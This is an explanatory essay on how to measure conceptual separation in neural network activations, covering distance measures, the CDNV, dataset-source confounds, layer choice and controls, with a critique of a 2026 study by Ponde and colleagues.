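# Conceptual separation in neural representations: how to measure it, and what happens to it on unseen, shifted and contested material

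## What conceptual separation is

A neural network has conceptual separation when different examples of one concept produce similar internal activity, and related concepts produce more similar activity than unrelated ones. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) explains the idea with cats, dogs and cars. People know that cats and dogs are different animals, but also that they have more in common with each other than either has with a car. Researchers want to know whether networks arrange concepts internally in the same way, partly because they hope that weak separation will give early warning of trouble on new material. It is harder to establish how far that hope is justified than to measure separation.

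### From a photograph or a sentence to a point

An artificial neural network consists of simple units stacked in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the result through a fixed function (Freiesleben 2023, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*). The input units hold the raw data, the output units hold the answer, and the units in between are called hidden units (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors.

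The activations of all the units in one layer for one input form an activation vector. If the layer has two units, the vector is a point you can plot on paper. Nobody can picture the 2,048-dimensional space of a layer with 2,048 units, but distances work the same way there. A hundred photographs of cats produce a hundred points, and the average of those points, taken number by number, is their centroid. The within-class variance is the average squared distance of the points from that centroid, so it grows as the points spread out.

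Image classifiers are often convolutional networks, in which each unit connects only to neighbouring units in the previous layer. On the usual account, early layers respond to colours and textures, middle layers to parts such as eyes and fur, and the last layers to whole animals. Räz (2023) describes this account in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* and asks how well it has been verified. A final step turns the last hidden layer's vector into a score for each category. Ponde and colleagues use this vector, which has 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50 and 1,280 in MobileNetV2, two widely used image classifiers.

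A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer holds a separate vector for every token, so a sentence of ten tokens gives ten vectors per layer. To get one vector for the whole sentence, Ponde and colleagues average the final layer's vectors. The average has 2,880 numbers for GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI with public weights, and 1,024 for BERT-large, an older and much smaller model. In GPT-OSS-20B, each token's vector depends only on the words up to that point, while in BERT it depends on the whole sentence.

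### Two requirements that can come apart

Conceptual separation has two parts. Coherence is how similar the activations are for different examples of one concept. Relational order means that related concepts lie closer together than unrelated ones. A network can have either without the other, and a made-up layer with two units is enough to show this.

A layer might place the centroid of the cats at (0, 0), that of the dogs at (3, 0) and that of the cars at (10, 0). Each concept has four examples, one unit to the left of, to the right of, above and below its centroid, so every within-class variance is 1. This layer has conceptual separation because the groups are tight and the cats' centroid is 3 units from the dogs' but 10 from the cars'.

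If the dogs and the cars swap places, every group stays exactly as tight as before, so coherence is preserved, and a simple rule could still sort the examples without a mistake. But relational order is lost, because the cats' nearest neighbours are now cars.

In the opposite case, the centroids are back where they started, but each example is 8 units from its centroid, so the within-class variance rises to 64. One of the cats is now at (8, 0), which is 2 units from the car centroid, 5 from the dog centroid and 8 from its own. A table of average positions would still look perfect, because the centroids are in the right order.

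Whether a cluster is tight depends on the other distances in the same layer, because units of distance have no meaning outside the layer that produced them. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, makes the same point about clusters in general, which depend on some points being close compared with the overall spread of points in the same network. In the example, a variance of 1 is small only because the centroids are 3 and 10 apart.

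Both properties occur in real systems. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion v1.4, which generates images from written prompts. The experiment put each of ten concepts (including horse, pony, donkey, car and castle) into the same 50 sentence templates and recorded the activations in one middle layer, halfway through the generation of each image. Prompts for the same concept formed tight clusters, and concepts that people regard as related tended to lie near one another. However, this design makes coherence fairly easy to get, because all fifty prompts for "horse" contain the word "horse", while a hundred photographs of cats may have no pixels in common.

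### Why right answers do not settle the matter

A network can give the right label for a bad reason. Freiesleben cites the well-known classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. As long as the test photographs of wolves have snow in them too, its accuracy looks fine. Freiesleben sorts the features on which a classifier might rely into four kinds, using a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes:

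- features that define the class, such as the shape of the object
- cues that people also use, such as shoelaces
- cues that are reliable but that people do not use, such as a texture typical of sweaters
- accidents of the particular dataset, such as a background

A single accuracy figure is compatible with any mixture of these.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect how similar the confused concepts are. Mistaking a leopard for a cheetah seems less bad than mistaking it for an elephant, but the simplest way of scoring a classifier counts each as one error. Two networks with equal accuracy can therefore differ greatly in which concepts they place close together.

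Examining a model's representations does not reveal every shortcut. If every wolf photograph has snow in it, a classifier that responds to snow may well produce a tight cluster for wolves, which will look like coherence. Only examples that separate wolves from snow, such as a husky in snow or a wolf on grass, can show which one the classifier is responding to.

### Three situations under one name

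"Out of distribution" means, roughly, that inputs differ from those a network was trained on. Ponde and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase has several definitions. It is easy to confuse three situations it covers, and the same measurement should be interpreted differently in each.

An unseen category is one that was not among the labels the network learned to predict. Rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns, is an unseen category for a classifier trained on the standard labels of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The training images may have included similar shapes and colours, but nothing in training rewarded the network for grouping rangoli together. Ponde and colleagues use "out of distribution" only for unseen categories. This definition fits language models poorly because they learn to predict words and have no fixed list of topics.

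In a within-class shift, the concept stays the same and the conditions change. Streets in India and Turkey are all streets, but their vegetation, vehicles and road markings differ. If a network is trained on the concept in one setting and its activations drift in another, the drift may mean that something it learned does not carry over, or it may equally be an accurate response to real differences between the settings, such as the vegetation.

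A contested category is one whose boundary human annotators often disagree about, and hate speech is the standard example. Ponde and colleagues discuss contested categories alongside unseen and shifted material, but contested material need not be out of distribution. A model could have trained on thousands of posts like those in the test, and people would still dispute which are hateful. Weak separation on a contested category may therefore be due to disagreement in the labels as much as to the network.

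### The study by Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee

Ponde and colleagues ask whether networks represent the examples of a concept coherently and place related concepts closer together. They examine two image models, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, and two text models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large. One test compares trained image categories (cats, dogs and cars) with unseen ones (rangoli and microscopy images). Another compares images of the same concept under different conditions, using Indian and Turkish roads, and sleeping and standing cats. The language test uses three pairs of topics that become harder for people to tell apart: computer science and Shakespeare, information security and the theory of computation, and hateful and non-hateful tweets from the 2020 US election. Most categories have 100 examples. They compare the distances between vectors and how activation spreads over the units. They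 call their findings "indicative rather than conclusive", and they examine only the final layer of the language models.

### Does a cluster amount to a concept?

Philosophers were arguing long before current models existed about whether a network has the concept of a cat if its representations of cats form a tight cluster. Shea makes a careful case for inferring what a network represents from its clusters. Trained networks often correctly classify examples that were not in their training data, which counts against his opponent's view that a network merely has enough spare capacity to fit its training examples and that there is nothing further to explain. The particular weights can't explain this success either, because networks trained on the same task usually end up with quite different weights.

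Shea proposes clusters as something that such networks could share. Points that lie close together in a hidden layer have similar effects on the next layer, so membership of a cluster makes a causal difference. New examples often land in the clusters that the training examples formed. Shea argues that this leads to the right answer because the new examples share some property with the old ones, and that property matters to the task. Anyone who has to mention the property to explain the network's success is already treating the cluster as having content, something like "this thing has property P".

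Shea can point to NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that converted written text into speech sounds. It was trained to output individual sounds, but its hidden layer also separated vowels from consonants. Elman trained a network to predict the next word in a text, and it separated nouns from verbs and animate nouns from inanimate ones. An example can also fall into the cluster for a property it lacks, and the network will then usually mislabel it. Shea treats whether clusters can be wrong in this way as a test of real representation.

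Shea's theory applies only if the network classifies new examples correctly, these examples fall into the same clusters as the training examples, they do so because of a shared property, and that property is relevant to the trained task. Being a rangoli is irrelevant to an ImageNet classifier's task, so the absence of a rangoli cluster would not count against the theory. Shea also concedes that his account does not extend to conceptual representation. A cluster represents a whole claim about the input, such as "this is a cat", and has no separate part for "cat" that could be used in other claims.

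In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) reject the philosopher Paul Churchland's view that similarity of meaning can be understood as closeness in activation space. They argue that he confuses activation space with a space of meanings. The axes of an activation space are the activity levels of units, whereas the axes of a space of meanings would have to be properties, such as hardness or animacy. Showing that two inputs are close in activation space therefore doesn't establish that they are close in meaning.

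Churchland appealed to Laakso and Cottrell's technique for comparing networks with different numbers of units. Fodor and Lepore think the technique addresses how brains of different sizes can be in similar states, which is not a question about meaning. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* also concludes that someone sympathetic to Churchland cannot use the technique to meet Fodor and Lepore's challenge.

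They add that things are always similar in some respect. A dog resembles a cat but is not even roughly a cat. Neighbours in a space of faces may look alike if one of its axes is nose width, but they won't if that axis is replaced with the body weight of the face's owner.

Much of this attack targets a full theory of meaning, one that would explain when sentences are true and how their parts combine. Measuring conceptual separation doesn't require such a theory, but the point about respects still applies. A short distance between cats and dogs might come from fur, from four legs, or from the living rooms where people photograph their pets, and we can't tell which from the distance alone.

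The same problem affects single concepts, even under a lenient standard for having one. Räz requires only abilities, not consciousness or mental states, but he distinguishes a concept's extension (the things that fall under it) from its meaning, which includes connections such as the fact that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Researchers identify a concept by a set of examples, which is part of its extension, and many meanings fit the same set. A network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. Freiesleben notes that if the basketballs are the only orange objects in a collection, a direction in activation space that picks them out may represent orange rather than basketballs.

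Freiesleben therefore says that part of a model represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. The part must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering it must change what the model can do with the concept. Clusters are evidence only for the first condition. The studies of single units he reviews show why the second matters. Removing units that respond to some category reduced performance on a class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

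A network may also have concepts for which people have no word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts any coherent, reusable unit of information in a network as a concept, whether or not a person could describe it. Räz would reserve the term for things people can grasp. Under either definition, a person chose the label and collected the examples. If a network's representations of a hundred pictures of rangoli are scattered, the network does not group them as rangoli, but it may still group them by colour, by symmetry, or by something nobody has named.

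## Choosing the examples, the layer and the vector

Before measuring the distance between concepts, researchers must choose which examples represent each concept, which layer to read, and how to turn that layer's output into one vector. Any of these choices can create separation that has nothing to do with the concepts, or hide separation that exists.

### How many examples

Ponde and colleagues mostly use 100 examples per concept. These are enough for an average distance, since they give 4,950 pairs, but too few for some other purposes, such as checking whether a flat boundary can separate two concepts. A straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper in any way, unless they lie in a row. In general, a flat boundary can do this with one more point than the space has dimensions. So a flat boundary can almost always separate 200 sentences perfectly in the 2,880-dimensional space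 of GPT-OSS-20B, however they are labelled.

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, ran into this limit when they compared scientific abstracts by topic in 11 language models. They dropped economics and quantitative finance, which had fewer than 4,000 abstracts each, because some of the models' vectors contain more than 4,000 numbers. Perfect separation is meaningful only when it is measured on examples that were not used to fit the boundary.

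The examples should also be independent. A hundred frames from one video are closer to one example than to a hundred. When Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) collected Flickr photographs for *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, they took at most ten per photographer per month and put no photographer's pictures in both the training and the test set.

### Telling where a picture came from

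Ideally, two sets of examples differ only in the concept. But researchers often download one dataset per concept, so the dataset changes along with the concept. This is a problem because networks are very good at telling datasets apart.

Torralba and Efros showed in 2011, with a game called "Name That Dataset", that images carry signs of the dataset they came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three large web collections. Their network named the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, managed 45.4%. A linear probe (a linear classifier trained on frozen activations) reached 76.2% using a network that had learned from ImageNet without labels and had never trained on the three collections. This is the most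 worrying result for our purposes, because it means ordinary activations contain information about the source even if nobody trained the network to find it.

Liu and He think the networks use differences in content as well as technical traces, because accuracy stayed fairly high after they blurred the images or added noise. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, disagree. The collections have different typical image sizes, and shrinking an image to the network's input size leaves faint marks that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou fed meaningless computer-generated textures to three trained classifiers. When given 1,000 textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common image size in the DataComp collection, each classifier assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp.

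It hardly matters who is right when measuring a concept, since neither image size nor the habits of a collection's curators are part of the concept. In a more important result, Saleknia and Sabokrou took frozen activations from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, and clustered them into three groups without using the source labels. Even when they matched groups to collections as favourably as possible, only 47% of images were assigned to the right collection. A linear probe on the same activations classified 67% correctly. So a probe can use a source signal that has little effect on which points lie close together, and measures based on distance may be less affected by it.

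You can't rely on that, though. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten models for microscope images of tissue, where laboratories differ in how they stain their samples. They looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of every image and computed

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same medical centre).

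Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, scoring 1.2. In the other nine models, the medical centre influenced which images lay close together more than the disease did. The same index works for any concept whose examples come from several sources, but 1 is a fair dividing line only if, by chance, two examples are as likely to share the concept as to share the source.

Ramos and colleagues found traces of compression, sharpening and resizing in many of the 47 image networks they tested. They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, networks were worse at picking out the other photograph of the same subject when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the given one. One network's score fell from near-perfect to below 85%.

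Another of their experiments suggests that mixing sources within each concept would greatly reduce the problem. They classified each test image by its nearest neighbours, and varied which training images shared its processing settings. When the settings lined up with the category, accuracy changed markedly for the sensitive networks. When the settings were random across all categories, accuracy was usually only slightly below the baseline. Putting every image through the same resizing does not fully remove the differences between sources. Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank all their images to half the final size and enlarged them again, and their classifiers still identified the source about 70% of the time, down from about 85%.

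Ponde and colleagues appear to have taken their cats and dogs from one Kaggle collection and their cars from another. Cats may lie closer to dogs than to cars partly because the cat and dog images share a source. The effect may well be small, since Ramos and colleagues found the greatest sensitivity in networks trained to match images with captions, and the two networks Ponde and colleagues used are plain classifiers. But it would be easy to check with a second collection that contains cats, dogs and cars. You would compare cats from the first collection only with dogs and cars from the second, so that every comparison is between the same two sources. Ponde and colleagues' Indian and Turkish road images also come from different collections.

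An easier check needs no new images. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes earlier work that cut a small, apparently blank piece of background from each image in a benchmark. If these pieces are enough to tell two concepts apart, something other than the concept accounts for at least part of the separation.

### Matching texts

Text datasets have the same problem. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a classifier to tell apart passages from C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, three datasets filtered in similar ways from the same web crawl. Its accuracy was 74.8%. On C4 and FineWeb alone, accuracy was 87%, and removing line breaks, bullet points and other formatting reduced it to 72%. Formatting explains some of the difference between these two datasets,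 but they also differ in wording and subject matter.

Ponde and colleagues avoid this for hate speech by taking both sets from a single corpus of tweets. Their computer science and Shakespeare sets are much less well matched. The computer science set contains modern definitions such as "Time complexity measures how an algorithm's runtime grows with input size", while the Shakespeare set contains lines from the plays. The sets differ in century, register and purpose as well as topic, and any of these differences could separate the vectors. Plain modern sentences about Shakespeare would make a fairer comparison.

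It is less obvious how closely to match vocabulary. Saglam and colleagues masked the specialised words in their abstracts, starting with the rarest. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable after only 10% of the keywords were masked, while other pairs of topics stayed separable until 50–60% were. Even if the first pair differs only in its jargon, jargon is part of what makes a text belong to a field, and matching two sets on everything eventually removes the concept itself. Since there is no single correct level of matching, it's better to report the result with and without it.

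### Which layer

For image classifiers, researchers usually choose the layer just before the final step. The final step can only draw flat boundaries between categories, so training pushes the trained categories apart in this layer.

The reasoning is weaker for categories outside the labels. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained networks on broad labels, each covering several narrower categories, and checked whether the narrower categories formed clusters. In ResNet-50, clustering generally improved with depth, but less steadily than linear probe accuracy. The best layer also depended on normalisation, the steps in some networks that keep activations on a common scale, so I would not assume that the last hidden layer is the best one for rangoli.

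For language models, most work from 2025 and 2026 favours the middle layers. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as sorting texts and grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, with average gains of 2% to 16%. The best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in the training task, which is predicting the next word for most of these models. BERT changed less from layer to layer than the left-to-right models did.

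Other results point the same way:

- Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, found that the final layer alone was rarely the best choice, in image models as well as text models.
- *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews work on multilingual models in which the match between languages grew until about three-quarters of the way through and then declined, as if the last layers were returning to a particular language.
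- *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) used the geometry of concepts to predict a model's errors, and the predictions worked best at layers 12 and 13 of 27 on two tasks with a Llama model.

*Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) summarises the traditional picture as words in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning in the upper ones, but notes that middle layers can hold useful information that the last one lacks. In line with the traditional picture, Saglam and colleagues found that scientific topics became easier to separate towards the final layers. This is compatible with Skean and colleagues' results because the two studies tested different things. Saglam and colleagues tested whether a flat boundary exists, which is possible even between groups that are badly spread out, whereas Skean and colleagues tested how useful the vectors are for a range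 of tasks.

Neighbouring layers can also differ. In the Gemma models, some layers draw on the whole text and others only on nearby words, and separability rose and fell as the two kinds alternated. A result from a single layer may therefore be unrepresentative, and poor separation at the final layer doesn't rule out good separation earlier. It is safest to measure every layer and report all the results. Anyone who needs a single layer should choose it using different examples from those used to report its separability, since the best of 40 layers will look good partly by luck.

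### From many tokens to one vector

The main alternative to averaging a sentence's token vectors is to take only the last one, as Saglam and colleagues do.

In a left-to-right model, the average of the token vectors and the last token's vector contain different information. In the sentence "The bank was muddy after the flood," the vector for "bank" depends only on "The bank", so it contains nothing about mud, but it still counts toward the average. The last token's vector can contain information from the whole sentence, but training has shaped it to predict the next token. It also depends on which token comes last, which might be a full stop in one set of examples and a hashtag in the other.

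Averaging mixes in words read without their full context in GPT-OSS-20B but not in BERT, so a comparison of the two models based on averages is not quite like for like. BERT's last token is only a marker that the model adds to the end of every text, and there is no particular reason to expect it to summarise the sentence.

Averaging over tokens also cancels out more of the random variation between them in long texts than in short ones. A concept with longer examples may therefore look more coherent just because of their length.

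### When a few dimensions dominate

Some dimensions of an activation vector can have much larger values than the rest. Batra and colleagues note that a few directions often account for most of the variation in a trained network's activations. How to handle the large values depends on whether they vary.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors from zero. If one dimension is always close to 100, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999. Centring subtracts the average vector, here (100, 0.5, 0.5), so that the two vectors point in opposite directions and their similarity is −1. It doesn't change the straight-line distances between vectors.

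A large dimension that varies for irrelevant reasons distorts the separability ratio more. This ratio is the average distance between examples of two concepts divided by the average distance between examples of the same concept, so 1.0 means no separation. Suppose two concepts differ by 2 in one dimension, while a second dimension is +50 or −50 equally often in both. The ratio is then 1.02, so the concepts look almost identical. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation raises the ratio to 2.41.

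Rescaling also magnifies dimensions that contain little but noise. The averages and standard deviations must come from all the concepts together, because centring each concept on its own average would put every centroid in the same place and erase the separation. A milder option is to rescale each vector to length one, which improved clustering for Nguyen and Kornblith without changing the overall pattern. Readers need to know if the conclusion changes with the scaling.

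### Three controls

If the examples of one concept are split in half at random, the two halves should show no separation, so any separation measured between them indicates the measure's noise level. Liu and He ran a version of this test by training a network to tell apart three random subsets of one image collection. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images by memorising them, but stayed at about 33%, the chance level, on new ones.

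The split also exposes errors in the arithmetic. With 100 examples in each half, the ratio should be about 1.0. But if the average distance within a half includes each example's zero distance from itself, that average is 1% too low and the ratio becomes 100/99, about 1.010. Ponde and colleagues do not say whether they leave these zeros out. Repeating the split many times shows how much the ratio varies by chance, which is also the idea behind a permutation test.

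**An untrained network** has random weights, but similar inputs still tend to produce similar activations. Liu and He trained a linear probe on such a network and got 6.7% on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, where guessing would give 0.1%. Networks trained without labels reached 68.0% and 76.7%. The same happens with text, because sentences that share many words also share many token vectors, whatever the weights are. Only separation above the untrained network's level is evidence of learning.

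A control pair that is clearly distinct but matched on topic can show whether a measure detects differences within one topic. Without that check, a finding of no separation between two contested categories may only mean that the measure can't detect such differences. A pair like Shakespeare and computer science can't rule this out, because the topics are so far apart. Saglam and colleagues provide a better example. They gave chat models the same questions with and without one sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning, and the two versions were even easier to separate than the scientific topics. That difference is rather easy to detect, because the added sentence is always the same. For election tweets, a more demanding control would compare posts supporting one candidate with posts supporting the other.

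### A protocol in order

1. Write down the concept, and list the differences between the sets that should not count.
2. Collect at least 200 independent examples per concept, so that each random half has 100. Use two or more sources, and take every concept from every source.
3. Match the sets on length, register and format, and process all the files in the same way.
4. Set some examples aside for choosing the layer and computing the scaling.
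5. Record every layer. For text, keep both the average and the last token's vector.
6. Run the three controls, with the same code and the same number of examples as the main comparison.
7. Measure the concepts themselves, within and across sources, with raw and rescaled vectors.
8. Report the results next to the controls, including the layers and settings at which the separation disappears.

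## Measuring separation by distance

Once every example is a vector, separation depends on how far apart the vectors are. The choice of distance measure can change which concepts appear to be neighbours. Ponde and colleagues use Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis distances on their image networks.

### Three distances, three answers

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors. You subtract one vector from the other, square the differences, add the squares and take the square root. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

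Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector is from a concept's centroid relative to the concept's usual spread. If the units vary independently of one another, you divide the difference in each unit by the concept's standard deviation in that unit, then continue as for Euclidean distance. The general formula also allows for units that vary together:

d(x) = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)]

Here m is the centroid and S is the covariance matrix, a square table of how strongly each pair of units varies together across the concept's examples.

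A hypothetical layer has two units, and the cats' centroid in it is (3, 4). The cats have a standard deviation of 2 in the first unit and 0.5 in the second, and the two units vary independently. There are three new images, and a different one is closest to the cats under each distance.

| New image | Euclidean | Cosine | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at (3, 2) | **2.0** | 0.057 | 4.0 |
| B at (6, 8) | 5.0 | **0** | 8.1 |
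| C at (6, 4) | 3.0 | 0.057 | **1.5** |

Image B activates both units exactly twice as strongly as the average cat. Cosine distance ignores overall strength, so B's distance from the cats' centroid is zero. A and C are also the same cosine distance from the centroid, because they lie in the same direction from zero. Euclidean distance ignores how cats usually vary, so it ranks A closest even though A differs from the centroid in the unit where cats hardly vary. Mahalanobis distance accounts for that variation but ignores the absolute size of a gap, so a tiny difference can count as a huge one if the concept barely varies in that direction. The Mahalanobis distance from the cats' centroid to the dogs' will also usually change if you replace the cats' covariance with the dogs', which is a good reason to use one covariance matrix pooled from both.

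### A covariance matrix from a hundred examples

Mahalanobis distance is hard to estimate reliably in a real network layer. ResNet-50's last hidden layer has 2,048 units, so its covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and Ponde and colleagues have 100 images per concept to estimate them from.

Two points on a sheet of paper always lie on a line, and their variance at right angles to that line is zero. Similarly, 100 vectors vary around their centroid in at most 99 directions. The estimated variance in the other 1,949 directions is zero, and the formula cannot be computed because it divides by the variance. Pooling three concepts raises the number of usable directions to only 297.

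Some software avoids the error by using a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions with zero variance. The resulting distances are useless for measuring coherence, because as long as the 100 vectors vary in 99 independent directions, each vector is about 9.9 from the centroid, whatever the images look like.

The usual remedy is to regularise the matrix, which means adjusting it so that no direction has zero variance. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *Knowledge Fermentation*, say that researchers typically shrink the estimate toward the identity matrix, the matrix for a cloud that spreads equally in all directions:

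S′ = (1 − λ)S + λvI

In this formula, v is the average variance per unit, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A higher λ brings the result closer to Euclidean distance.

The distance depends heavily on λ. With 100 examples and λ = 0.1, a step in one of the 1,949 unobserved directions counts about 14 times as much as an equal step in a typical observed direction, compared with about 5 times as much when λ = 0.5. New images of cats will lie partly in the unobserved directions, so they will appear further from the centroid than the images used to estimate the covariance. Measuring within-class distances therefore requires examples that were not used in that estimate.

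Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues propose a more selective method. They find the directions in which some classes vary most, then measure the variance along those directions in other classes. A direction gets special treatment only if the other classes also vary more than usual along it. The method assumes that all the classes vary in the same ways, and in their controlled studies it helped more when this was closer to true. Cats and dogs may well share variation in pose and lighting, but I see less reason to expect this of cats and microscopy images.

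Ponde and colleagues' Mahalanobis distances put cats, dogs and cars in the same order as the other two measures, which is some reassurance that the order is right. But the values are hard to interpret because the researchers don't mention regularisation, so we don't know how they inverted the covariance matrix.

### The separability ratio and the CDNV

The separability ratio, the average distance between two concepts divided by the average distance within one, works with pairs of examples. The class-distance normalised variance (CDNV) starts from the centroids instead. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, introduced it while studying neural collapse, the tendency of a trained classifier's activations to shrink onto their class centroids. If two concepts have within-class variances v₁ and v₂, and D is the distance between their centroids,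 then

CDNV = (v₁ + v₂) / (2D²)

A lower CDNV means better separation. The made-up layer has cats at (0, 0), dogs at (3, 0) and cars at (10, 0). With a variance of 1 in each concept, the CDNV is 1/9, or 0.11, for cats and dogs and 0.01 for cats and cars. With a variance of 64, the values are 7.1 and 0.64.

The ratio and the CDNV contain the same information if the ratio uses squared distances. This follows because the average squared distance from a point to the examples of a concept equals the squared distance from that point to the concept's centroid plus the within-class variance. *Geometric Mean Improves Loss For Few-Shot Learning* (2025) also uses this identity.

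1. Take one example of the first concept. Its average squared distance to the second concept's examples is its squared distance to the second centroid, plus v₂.
2. Average this over all the first concept's examples. By the same fact, their average squared distance to the second centroid is D² + v₁, so the average squared distance between the concepts is D² + v₁ + v₂.
3. Within one concept, the two centroids are the same and D is zero. The average squared distance is 2v₁ for the first concept and 2v₂ for the second, and the mean of these is v₁ + v₂.
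4. Divide the result of step 2 by that of step 3:

ratio = 1 + D² / (v₁ + v₂) = 1 + 1 / (2 × CDNV)

For the cats and dogs above, the average squared distance is 11 between concepts and 2 within them. The ratio is 5.5, which equals 1 + 1/(2 × 1/9).

This makes it possible to convert Ponde and colleagues' results for language models, which are ratios of cosine distances, into CDNVs. If you rescale two vectors to length one, the squared Euclidean distance between them is twice their cosine distance. The factor of two cancels in the ratio, so a cosine ratio is a ratio of average squared distances between rescaled vectors. For GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio of 1.406 for computer science and Shakespeare corresponds to a CDNV of about 1.23, and the ratio of 1.012 for hateful and non-hateful tweets corresponds to a CDNV of about 42. The conversion assumes that Ponde and colleagues divided one average by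 another rather than averaging separate ratios.

The CDNV is much more sensitive than the ratio. A ratio of 1.010 would give a CDNV of 50, and 1.014 would give 36. A CDNV computed directly from the sample averages would also be about 50 by chance if both samples of 100 were drawn at random from one concept. It would be infinite if their centroids were identical, but the centroids always differ slightly, which brings it down to about 50. The random split described earlier can show whether 42 differs from that.

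When the distances in each average are similar in size, the ratio of unsquared distances is roughly the square root of the ratio of squared distances. A cosine ratio of 1.41 then corresponds to a Euclidean ratio of only about 1.19 on the same rescaled vectors. Anyone who compares one study's Euclidean ratio with another's cosine ratio is therefore likely to see a difference between models that isn't there.

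Published values of the CDNV have a similar problem, because not everyone uses the same formula:

- Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, leave out the 2 in the denominator, which doubles every value.
- Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, use the variance of only one concept. The value for cats and dogs may then differ from the value for dogs and cats.
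- *Contrastive Consolidation of Top-Down Modulations Achieves Sparsely Supervised Continual Learning* (2025) prints the formula with D instead of D². If that is what the code computes, doubling every activation doubles the result, although nothing about the separation has changed.

These measures all compare two concepts at a time. Galanti and colleagues contrast this with earlier measures that compare each class with the centre of the whole dataset and average the results. Such an average can indicate good separation even if two classes have merged.

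*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) uses an index that divides the smallest distance between any two examples of different concepts by the largest distance between any two examples in the combined set. For the cats and dogs above, this gives 1/5, or 0.2. Unlike an average, the index shows whether two concepts touch anywhere, but a single mislabelled dog photograph could bring it down to almost zero.

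### Variance that doesn't matter

A CDNV of 1.23 means that the average within-class variance is 1.23 times the squared distance between the centroids. This is surprising for computer science and Shakespeare, which hardly anyone would confuse. The value is high because the CDNV adds up the variance in every direction, and most of those directions may have nothing to do with the difference between the two concepts.

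If two concepts each have a standard deviation of 2 in one unit and 0.5 in another, and their centroids are 2 apart, their CDNV is 4.25/4, or 1.06, regardless of the direction between the centroids. The concepts barely overlap if their centroids differ only in the second unit, where they are four standard deviations apart, but overlap heavily if the centroids differ only in the first, where they are one standard deviation apart.

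Luthra and colleagues therefore use a directional CDNV, which counts only the variance along the line joining the two centroids and divides it by D². In the example, it is 0.06 in the first case and 1 in the second. In image networks trained without labels, they found that the directional value fell sharply during training even when the ordinary CDNV stayed large, so an ordinary CDNV close to 1 does not show that a classifier would fail.

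The remaining variance can make a concept look less coherent, but some of it may be useful because it separates other concepts. A network that encodes both shape and colour must keep red squares apart from blue ones, and this gap counts as within-class variance when the concept is "square". Luthra and colleagues prove that if two independent ways of dividing the same images both have a small directional CDNV, the directions that separate the classes in each must be nearly at right angles. They found these near-right angles in networks trained on artificial images that varied in shape, size, colour and pattern.

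### Testing the order of concepts

Relational order involves several concepts, not just the one pair considered so far. The standard test is to list the distance between every pair of concepts in a matrix and check whether it agrees with a second matrix from outside the network. Ponde and colleagues mention representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares sets of distances in this way.

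The second matrix can come from people who rate how similar the concepts are. Since the ratings and the network's distances are on unrelated scales, researchers compare their ranks. Take cats, dogs, cars and trucks, which form six pairs. People might rank the pairs from most to least similar as cat–dog, car–truck, dog–car, cat–car, dog–truck and cat–truck. A network might swap the first two pairs, and also the fourth and fifth. Spearman's rank correlation is

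ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Four of the pairs are out by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.89. A value of 1 would be perfect agreement, and unrelated rankings would give about 0.

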